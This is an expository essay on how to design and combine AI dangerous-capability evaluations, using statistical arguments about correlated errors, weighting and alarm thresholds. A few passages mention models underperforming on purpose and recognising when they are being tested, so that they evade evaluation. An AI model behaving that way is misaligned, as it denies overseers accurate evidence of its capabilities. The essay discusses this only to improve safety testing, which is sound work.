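# Small vetted sets and large varied ensembles of AI evaluations

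## What AI evaluations are used to predict

An AI evaluation is a test that provides evidence of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Companies run evaluations on large general-purpose models before releasing them, and government institutes run their own. Much of this work concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risk, that release decisions depend partly on the results. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

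Evaluators can assemble a small set of carefully checked AI tests, or gather many varied ones and interpret the results together. It is not obvious which set gives better warning of a dangerous capability, and the answer depends partly on what the set has to predict.

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, exercises from security competitions in which the solver gets past a program's defences to find a hidden piece of text. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) ranks these tasks by how long the fastest human team needed, from a few minutes to about a day. Letting a model attack a real company to see whether it succeeds would be irresponsible, so a Cybench task serves as a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the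 dangerous one.

For biology, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) describes another kind of proxy. As part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, Google asked specialists to judge whether two versions of its Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Google used the ability to answer these questions as a proxy for the ability to help someone make a weapon.

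A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer or regulator must act. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns whether a model can "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere. Google's cyber threshold concerns help with "high impact cyber attacks".

### Present abilities, later systems and harm

An evaluation score can be used as evidence about the system being tested, a system that hasn't been built yet, or real-world harm. Checking that a score is good evidence for one of these may not show that it is good evidence for the others.

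Testers can check a prediction about the present system by testing the system again with more effort. They can give the model better tools, train it further on the task, or hand it to another team. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case in which better tools made a large difference. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. A project named Naptime then built new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the errors on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

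Nobody can test a future AI system, so forecasters have to extrapolate from current ones and wait to see whether they were right. In November 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A later estimate put the doubling time at 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Both models had saturated the institute's tests, so their position relative to the trends is very uncertain, and it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

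Forecasts have done better under laboratory conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a law, fitted only on small models, that predicts whether a capability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times more computing power. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint on small neural networks, forecasts made roughly 15% of training ahead gave intervals for when a named ability would appear, and these contained the true time in 39 of 40 cases. According to the preprint, it has not been established that the method applies to the largest models. Both results concern abilities that researchers had chosen beforehand, and forecasting these is much easier than anticipating an ability that nobody had thought of.

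Harm needs a different check again, because capability is only one of its ingredients. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, report a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that makes the point compactly:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

A capability evaluation gives direct evidence about only the first factor. UK AISI, the institute behind the cyber trend above, notes in its account of Mythos Preview that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say for sure whether the model would be able to attack a well-defended system.

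One way to get closer to measuring harm is to test how people perform with a model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose trials of uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model beyond what ordinary tools already allow. Some participants work with search engines and other usual resources, some also use the model, and the model attempts the task alone. The uplift ratio is U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a flag for a novel capability. The ratio doesn't show the absolute level of performance, so a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U of 5 as a rise from 10% to 50%. Even these trials use proxy tasks, because participants cannot ethically build a weapon. Only actual incidents provide evidence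 without proxies, and few can yet be linked directly to AI.

### From a low score to low danger

Most uses of evaluations for safety rely on inferring from a system's low score that it is unlikely to be dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic AI risk, examines what this inference assumes. In its account, evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the system to perform those tasks. If the system succeeds, this triggers some action, such as withholding release. Failure is reassuring only if the evaluators knew the threats, chose proxies that track them, and tested the system at its full capability.

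When the concern is human misuse, evaluators must find every route that an attacker would find. This may be feasible for amateur attackers but is much harder for a state with its own experts. Evaluators face a higher standard when the concern is a system acting by itself against its developers' wishes, because the system may notice routes that no human has considered. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data that spots a biological threat people miss.

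A low score on a proxy task rules out danger only if every system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. The reverse need not be true, so a model may solve security puzzles and still be unable to rob a bank. But if the dangerous task can be done in even one way that doesn't require the proxy skill, a low score doesn't rule out danger. For example, a model that fails at taking software apart might still talk an employee into giving up a password.

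Evaluations are also used to predict the most a system can do. A success shows that the system can do at least that much, but a failure, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 5%, could reflect either a weak system or a weak tester. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes most risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case. Researchers try to reduce this bias by testing versions of a model without refusal training, giving it tools, or slightly modifying its internals. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, and access to unrestricted versions gives them an advantage until someone steals or publishes the model. To assess a system acting by itself, they would need to get close to its true limit. The system might also underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now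 more often distinguish test settings from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do. This seems right as a point of logic, but a low score can still be informative. How informative it is depends mainly on how often the tests miss a system that really is dangerous. Suppose an assessor gives a new model a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability, and harmless models score low 95% of the time. If the tests miss a dangerous model 5% of the time, a low score lowers the assessor's probability to about 1%. If they miss it half the time, the probability falls only to about 12%. The figures are invented, but the three premises determine the gap between the two results. Estimating the miss rate requires outcome validation, which means comparing scores with an outcome outside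 the test, such as a controlled trial or an incident.

Adding varied tests probably does most to support the premise about threats, since each new test may cover a route the others miss. Vetting probably does most to support the premise about proxies. Testing at full strength takes skilled labour, so spreading a fixed budget over a hundred tests allows only a weaker attempt at each. If all hundred attempts are weak, their errors are in the same direction and averaging does not remove them.

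Applying the inference to later systems requires further assumptions. Developers look for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add precautions when they see them. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind this plan. Some extend the premises above to threats and abilities that do not exist yet. The new ones are that the precursors are prerequisites, that they appear early enough for the next round of tests to catch them, that evaluators track everything that feeds into capability (data and algorithms as well as computing power), and that evaluators' forecasts are accurate. The plan fails if the gap between precursor and danger is shorter than the interval between tests, if both abilities arrive together, or if the dangerous one arrives without the expected precursor. Barnett and Thiergart added in 2024 that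 a good track record might justify some confidence in forecasts, but that none existed.

### Few vetted tests or many varied ones

A curated set is a small group of evaluations, each checked for quality and relevance before being included. A broad ensemble is a large, varied group of evaluations that are only lightly checked and are read together. Most real collections lie between the two. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues worked near the curated end when they chose five of Cybench's 40 tasks. They wanted tasks that were mainly offensive, related to writing malware, and ranged from easy to hard. A broad ensemble would have included all 40 tasks and every other available cyber benchmark.

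Comparing evaluation sets requires three properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Coverage is the share of relevant capabilities and threat routes that the set tests. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

A set of evaluations can be reliable but cover little. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the AILuminate benchmark, which measures how well chatbots resist prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons, the industry association that maintains the benchmark, put a high value on repeatable results when it designed the scoring. But the benchmark uses single prompts with no further conversation and leaves out expert attackers, who its designers say would draw out substantially more unsafe responses.

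Evaluations also commonly have broad coverage without validity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act through tools with little supervision. It finds broad coverage of risks but immature methods, with 34 of the 40 running in closed test environments and 28 scoring by fixed rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal from external validity. An evaluation lacks internal validity if high-scoring agents don't have the capability being tested, or if low-scoring agents do. It lacks external validity if the capability is real but does not carry over from the test to ordinary use.

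Studies of people can have the opposite problem. An uplift trial tests something close to the right question, but Vaccaro and colleagues found existing trials with too few participants, and repeating a small trial may give a quite different result.

A large number of tests does not necessarily cover a wide range of risks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks. Of these, 170 tested predefined risks with predetermined triggers, 33 searched for new instances of risks that people already anticipated, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A large ensemble drawn at random from these benchmarks would mostly test for risks that people had already identified. A curator choosing a small set to detect unforeseen behaviour would also have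 very few benchmarks to choose from.

### Four things called an ensemble

The word "ensemble" comes from several fields, and results about one kind of ensemble do not necessarily hold for another. An ensemble of evaluations applies many test procedures to the same AI system, and their results may not share a unit. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures hazardous knowledge on a statistical ability scale, resistance to misuse with a scoring guide, and refusal as a proportion, so the sum of the three would be meaningless.

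In a forecast ensemble, several models predict the same quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in one city, and forecasters combine the predictions into one. The predictions are all in the same unit, and forecasters can check them against the measured rainfall the next day. Most of the evidence on whether large groups beat small ones comes from ensembles of this kind.

Risk analysts build collections of risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues divide a field such as cybercrime into scenarios by attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely the chain of steps is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They then sample from these estimates many times to get a spread of possible losses. Each scenario describes a different path to harm, so it would make no sense to average them as if they were competing estimates of one quantity.

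AILuminate uses an ensemble of language models as automated judges. Each model classifies the same response as safe or unsafe, and a secret rule combines their verdicts. MLCommons chose the rule that gave the fewest false "safe" verdicts and the most repeatable results, although it also gave many false "unsafe" verdicts. Adding judges can make the grading more consistent, but it doesn't broaden the benchmark's coverage because it adds no tasks.

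### Turning a score into a forecast

Weather forecasters can learn from their errors because a forecast gives a probability to an event that later happens or does not. A benchmark score, such as "the model solved 60% of the tasks", describes past results. It becomes a forecast only when a rule converts it into the probability of some outcome.

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they examined relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and they warn against presenting these rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. After the adjustment, the estimates differ sevenfold, at about 1 exposure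 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. These estimates cover only exposure and don't measure the resulting injury.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used expert judgement to convert Cybench results into estimates of a criminal group's chance of success. In their scenario, the group has broken into a large company through targeted phishing emails and tries to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of succeeding without AI at 25%. For each of the five Cybench tasks, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve essentially everything in the benchmark.

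That condition has since been met. According to *Section 3*, the cyber chapter in an unofficial copy of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks on the model and it solved every one. So the rule now gives 40–65%, but only for a group that has access to the model's abilities and has already succeeded at phishing. The estimate also comes from a handful of experts who disagreed widely, and there is no count of real attacks to test it against. Once models solve every task, the rule gives the same forecast for any stronger model.

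Asking experts is also slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to whole attack scenarios with nine experts. One ransomware scenario has ten risk factors and five levels of benchmark performance, so each expert must give 50 estimates. Each estimate includes a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range.

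Vaccaro and colleagues propose learning the rule from data instead, using a regression of the form U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift measured in earlier trials, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much the expected uplift changes with that score. Evaluators would predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is alarmingly high. However, each benchmark adds a coefficient that can be estimated only from completed trials. With forty benchmarks and ten trials, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so researchers must use fewer benchmarks or set the weights some other way.

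## The mathematics of combining few or many measurements

Evaluators who cannot learn weights from completed trials can weight every evaluation equally and take the average. Forecasters call this an untrained ensemble, while a trained ensemble sets its weights from past accuracy. AI evaluations often report scores in different units, and results about averages apply only as far as evaluators can put those scores on a common scale. We assume for now that every evaluation estimates the same quantity, such as the length of cyber task that a model can complete.

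### Why an average beats its typical member

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly what averaging gains. Let f be the true value, Vᵢ the estimate from member i of the set, and wᵢ that member's weight, with the weights adding up to one. Let V̄ be the weighted average of the estimates. Each member's error then has two parts:

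Vᵢ − f = (Vᵢ − V̄) + (V̄ − f)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives three terms on the right. One of them is 2(V̄ − f) multiplied by the average of Vᵢ − V̄. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out, so the term vanishes. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(V̄ − f)² = Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − f)² − Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄)²

The squared error of an ensemble's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the members' spread around that average. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity.

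Suppose that a model's true ability is 60 on some scale and that three evaluations give estimates of 50, 62 and 74. Their squared errors are 100, 4 and 196, which average 100. The mean of the estimates is 62, and their squared distances from it are 144, 0 and 144, which average 96. The squared error of the mean is therefore 100 − 96 = 4, which matches its distance of 2 from the true value.

Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than the typical member, but it can be worse than the best one. In the example, the second evaluation alone does exactly as well as all three together, so anyone who knew beforehand that it was the most accurate would gain nothing by adding the others.

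Evaluators can calculate the spread without knowing the true value. The members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread, so when evaluations disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong. But evaluations that agree can also be wrong. Three evaluations that score the same model at 70, 72 and 74 have a spread of less than 3, yet their average is off by 12.

Making the members of an ensemble more varied can also make each of them worse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples, and withheld a different batch from each so that the five would learn different things. With 40 withheld from each, the ensemble's error was about the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples raised or lowered the error. A broad ensemble of AI evaluations involves a similar trade-off, since it gains variety by including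 tests that a curator would have rejected.

### How correlated errors limit large sets

The decomposition applies after the estimates are in. Comparing two sets of evaluations in advance requires some assumption about how their errors behave across many AI systems. Let s² be the variance of each evaluation's error from one system to the next, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two evaluations. The variance of an average of k evaluations is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of size s² and k(k − 1) covariances of size r·s², so

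error variance of the average = s²(1/k + (1 − 1/k)r)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/k, which shrinks towards zero as the set grows. If r is positive, the variance never falls below r·s², however many evaluations the set contains. Dividing s² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of evaluations:

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the errors of any two evaluations have correlation r, averaging the evaluations can be no more accurate than averaging 1/r independent ones of the same quality, however many are included. At r = 0.5, a hundred evaluations are slightly less accurate than two independent ones.

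Suppose a curated set has five evaluations and a broad ensemble has fifty, and that vetting halves the error variance of each test, from 2 in the broad ensemble to 1 in the curated set. The curated tests have r = 0.3. The broad ensemble has r = 0.5 in the case where its tests resemble each other and r = 0.1 in the case where they differ a lot. The last column adds a shared error of one unit, which affects all the evaluations in the same direction.

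| Set | Tests | Variance of each | r | Error variance of the average | Mean squared error with a shared error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Broad, similar tests | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Broad, dissimilar tests | 50 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.24 |

The ensemble of fifty tests beats the five vetted tests only if its tests are different enough that r is below about 0.20. Adding more tests of the same kind barely raises this threshold, which would be 0.22 even for an infinitely large ensemble. Beyond a few dozen tests, then, size matters much less than how different the tests are.

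Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so its square adds the same amount to every set's squared error. The correlation r doesn't capture this error, which is the same for every AI system. Weak elicitation, such as giving the models poor tools in every test, could produce it. With the shared error included, the dissimilar ensemble has only 14% less error than the curated set, down from 46%.

If vetting removes even a little of the shared error, the ranking can change again. Suppose the curators' extra effort on elicitation reduces the shared error in their five tests from 1 to 0.85, while it stays at 1 in the broad ensemble. The curated set's mean squared error falls to 0.44 + 0.72 = 1.16, which is below the ensemble's 1.24. Vetting could equally add a shared error that a more haphazard collection would lack, if the curators all hold the same mistaken belief about how models become dangerous.

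Evaluators cannot easily tell which of these cases they are in, because they don't know the models' true capabilities. They see only the disagreement among the tests, whose expected size is s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/k). This is 0.98 for the fifty similar tests in the table. Fifty tests with a variance of 1.1 and an r of 0.1 would disagree by almost the same amount, 0.97, but the error variance of their average would be 0.13, about an eighth of the figure for the similar tests. A fixed shared error does not affect the disagreement. Evaluators need outcome validation or a strong argument about where the errors come from to tell these cases apart.

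### Error correlation among language-model forecasters

Forecasting questions eventually get answers, so researchers can use them to measure r directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean only to 0.78.

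Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but this looks like a mistake. The formula printed in the paper does not give that figure, and the standard one gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. The value 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit for an unlimited number of forecasters with this correlation. With the corrected figure, averaging the three models leaves 85% of a single model's error variance. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average is still about 11 points too high.

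The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two forecasters answer questions that are truly coin flips, and their stated probabilities miss 50% by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's own mistake adds only 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their mistakes are independent. Spiro contrasts the models with human judges, for whom earlier research suggests correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that research used other questions, so the size of the real gap is hard to judge.

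Newer models seem to overlap as well. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model. The best mix took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on and gave no error margins, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

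Adding a noisier evaluation can reduce error more than adding a more precise one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing evaluation. If the first evaluation has an error variance of 1, averaging it with a second of the same quality whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first reduces the variance to 0.90. Averaging it instead with one that has twice the error variance but independent errors reduces the variance to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75.

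Correlated errors are common outside language models too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among models that forecast COVID-19 cases, which would limit the effective number of independent models to 1.7. None of these figures can be applied to dangerous-capability evaluations, because nobody has measured their errors in this way. But companies that work separately and use different methods can evidently produce forecasts with closely related errors, and the same may be true of organisations that build evaluations.

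### Why weights from past accuracy can fail

If some members are more accurate than others, it seems wasteful to give them all the same weight. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights calculated from each set's past errors. They concluded that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation r, the best weight on the first is

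w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

If the variances and correlation are known, combining the forecasts with this weight does at least as well as both the better forecast and the simple average. In practice, forecasters have to estimate these quantities from past errors, and the simple average then often does better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in the estimated weights, which come from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory behind this explanation. In the simple case where the estimated weight is independent of the two forecasts y₁ and y₂, it adds the following to the error variance of the combination:

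extra variance = var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight is one half. Estimating the weight can then only make the combined forecast less accurate, since the estimate will usually miss one half. The more the forecasts differ in accuracy, the further the best weight lies from one half, and the more likely an estimated weight is to improve on equal weighting.

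Claeskens and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a million repetitions. Each time, they generated 30 past values of a series, estimated the weights from them, and combined two forecasts of the next value. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%. A simpler method weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past error variance and ignores the correlation. It was at most about 1% worse than equal weights when the forecasts were similarly accurate, and it captured most of the gain when they were not. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the correlations.

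The penalty in that simulation was only 3–4% because there was one weight to estimate and nearly thirty past errors to estimate it from. With normally distributed errors and members of equal quality, least-squares theory gives an expected penalty of about p/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of estimated weights and n the number of past outcomes. For p = 1 and n = 28 this is 3.8%, close to the simulated result. Five evaluations have four free weights. With ten completed trials to learn from, the penalty would be 4/5, or 80%, and the curated set's error variance would rise from 0.44 to 0.79. With a hundred trials, the penalty would be about 4%. For fifty evaluations, ten trials would be too few to determine the weights.

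The optimal formula can also give an evaluation a negative weight, which is awkward for safety work. This happens to the noisier of two evaluations when their errors are closely correlated and one is much noisier than the other. For error variances of 1 and 2, the weight turns negative when the correlation r exceeds 0.71. A higher score on the noisier test would then lower the estimate of the model's capability. This can be statistically correct, because the noisier test cancels part of the other's error. But it would be hard to defend to a regulator, and it could hide a real increase in capability if the estimated correlation were wrong.

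Estimation error may not fully explain the puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) also consider weighting formulas that don't suit the data and the way analysts screen the candidates before combining them. The puzzle may also matter less than it seems. Claeskens and colleagues report that Smith and Wallis re-examined one well-known economic example and found that the simple average's advantage had no practical significance. For AI evaluations, the number of outcomes matters more than this debate. When there are few trials, equal weights are a sensible default, and a short record of success is not enough reason for a developer to favour some tests.

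### Small selected crowds

Research on human judgement gives some support to choosing a few good members. A selected crowd averages the judgements of a small group chosen for ability, weighting its members equally and excluding everyone else. The organiser only has to choose the members, without estimating a precise weight for each.

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) present four studies that support using well-chosen groups of three to six experts. Their later paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), points out that a group's average is often more accurate than the person the group regards as most knowledgeable. Relying on one expert is therefore riskier than relying on five.

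Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, had far more data. They studied fantasy soccer, a game in which millions of people choose players from the English Premier League and score points according to how those players do in real matches. Because the data included each participant's past results, the researchers could test whether a rule would pick a better group in advance. They found that smaller, smarter crowds identified beforehand beat the larger crowd. Many participants would also have done better by copying the strategy of someone who had done well in the past.

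More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that prediction markets and polls are equally effective at identifying the best forecasters. The advantage of relying on "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, held in both systems, and the paper advises managers to use small, select crowds.

These findings are compatible with the combination puzzle. The simulations by Claeskens and colleagues favoured equal weights when the forecasts were about equally good, while selection helps when skill varies a lot and the organiser can recognise it. Suppose a crowd of fifty contains ten skilled people with an error variance of 1 and forty others with a variance of 4, and r is 0.2 between any two people. The average of all fifty has an error variance of 0.70. The average of five skilled people has a variance of 0.36, so the small group does much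 better. But five people chosen at random have an expected variance of 1.20, so an organiser who can't recognise skill does better to keep everybody. If r were zero, even perfect selection would do harm, because the whole crowd would have a variance of 0.07, against 0.20 for the five skilled people.

How well a curator can recognise skill depends largely on the length of the track record. A curator might compare each of fifty evaluations with ten known outcomes. If the evaluations are all equally accurate, with independent and normally distributed errors, the one that looks best will typically seem to have less than a third of its true error variance by luck alone, and picking it would be no better than picking at random. Fantasy soccer supplies new results throughout a season, whereas few AI evaluations have even one outcome from outside the test.

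Curators of AI evaluations usually choose tests by inspecting the tasks, checking that the grading is correct, and asking whether the skill matters for the threat. This method needs no record of outcomes and can remove obvious defects, such as a task that nobody could solve. The studies of crowds support it only indirectly, because they mostly selected people by results. The finding about perceived knowledge is a reason not to assume that inspection also identifies the tests that best predict danger.

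### Breadth and precision on a fixed budget

So far the comparison has left out cost. Psychologists who design tests have long had to decide whether to use a limited amount of testing time to measure one ability precisely or many abilities roughly. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, in their work on choosing employees, described this as a choice between bandwidth and fidelity. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what precision costs. If two equivalent tasks have scores with a correlation of ρ, which is the reliability of a single task, then a test made of n such tasks has

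reliability = nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose an institute can afford sixty task runs and a single task has a reliability of 0.1. Using all sixty runs to test one capability gives a reliability of 0.87. Dividing them equally among six capabilities gives six tests, each with a reliability of 0.53. Fifty more runs on any one capability would therefore add only 0.34. Because of these diminishing returns, a broad, rough first pass is often a good use of money if someone follows up suspicious results with more precise tests. It is a poor choice if the first result is final, because at a reliability of 0.53 nearly half of the variation in scores is due to chance.

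The Spearman–Brown formula is almost the same as the one for the effective number, but it uses the correlation between scores and treats whatever the tasks have in common as the ability of interest. The effective number uses the correlation between errors, so whatever the members have in common counts as error. Two AI benchmarks might correlate highly because both measure hacking ability well, or because both reward skill at following instructions. Keeping the tests that agree best with the rest raises reliability in either case, so a curator who does this may be selecting for a common flaw. Studies of how much AI evaluations overlap mostly measure correlations between scores, so they cannot distinguish these explanations on their own.

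Vetting also uses up money that could pay for more tests. Suppose that the goal is a model's average ability over many threat routes, and that evaluators draw the routes they test at random from those that matter. Let τ² be the variance in the model's ability from one route to another and σ² the noise in a single run. With m routes and N runs in total, divided equally among them, the error variance is

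τ²/m + σ²/N

For a fixed number of runs, this is smallest when every run tests a new route. But someone has to build and check a test for each new route. If that takes h hours per route and each run takes one hour, the best number of runs per route is √(h·σ²/τ²).

With a budget of 100 hours, τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, the best plan depends on how long each test takes to set up. If a lightly checked test takes one hour, the best plan covers about 24 routes with roughly three runs each, and the error variance is 0.17. If a carefully vetted test takes ten hours, the best plan covers five routes with ten runs each, and the variance is 0.40. Vetting is worthwhile only if it reduces noise or bias enough to offset this difference. It could easily do so, since a shared error of half a unit would add 0.25 to the mean squared error of the lightly checked plan. If the light checks are already adequate, the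 time is better spent on more routes.

### Alarms that respond to a single test

An average over threat routes can hide a high score on one of them. A model that scores 10 out of 100 on nine routes and 90 on the tenth has an average of 18, but someone who wants to do harm needs only the tenth. Evaluators can avoid this with an any-test alarm, which goes off if at least one test indicates a dangerous capability. The tests can use different units, because each only has to produce a yes or a no.

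Assume that each test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and gives a false alarm for a harmless one 5% of the time. If k tests all look for the same capability and their errors are independent, then

chance of missing a dangerous model = 0.30ᵏ

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Three tests miss only 2.7% of dangerous models and give false alarms for 14% of harmless ones. Twenty tests miss almost no dangerous models but give false alarms for 64% of harmless ones, so an alarm from them is weak evidence of danger. If an assessor thought beforehand that a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, an alarm from the three tests would raise this to 63%, while an alarm from the twenty would raise it only to 28%. A developer who saw alarms for most harmless models would probably start to ignore the alarms.

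An all-test alarm goes off only if every test is positive. With three tests, this lowers the false alarm rate to about 1 in 8,000 but raises the chance of missing a dangerous model to 66%. Requiring two positive results out of three misses 22% of dangerous models and has a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a screening that only leads to further tests, an any-test alarm seems right, since a false alarm causes little more than some extra work.

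All these figures assume independent errors, which is the least plausible assumption for missed dangers. If the tests all fail on the same models, for instance because those models detect that they are being tested and deliberately underperform, then twenty tests miss 30% of dangerous models, just as three do. Even partial overlap limits the benefit of adding tests. Suppose every test misses the same 10% of dangerous models, and the tests miss the others independently, at a rate that keeps each test's total at 30%. Three tests together then miss 11%, and twenty miss 10%. This floor corresponds to the r·s² floor for an average.

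The overlap greatly affects how reassuring a set of negative results is. If the chance that the model is dangerous is again 20% before testing, three negative results from independent tests lower it to about 0.8%. If the tests share all their misses but their false alarms stay independent, three negative results lower it only to 8%. Evaluators who wrongly assumed independence would therefore understate the chance of danger tenfold.

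Evaluators can limit false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for each test, but each test then detects fewer dangerous models. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% with twenty independent tests, each test may give a false alarm only 0.26% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread among harmless and dangerous models, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models at a 5% false alarm rate would miss 74% at the stricter threshold. With three tests instead of twenty, it would miss 48%.

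This matters most for a capability that only one test in the set covers. If the set includes that test, the set of three detects the capability 52% of the time and the set of twenty 26% of the time. The twenty tests therefore detect it more often overall only if they are about twice as likely as the three to cover it. That could well be true if the twenty differ from one another, but is unlikely if they are variants of the same few tasks. Vetting affects the detection rates, because a test that separates harmless from dangerous models more clearly has a smaller drop in detection when its threshold goes up.

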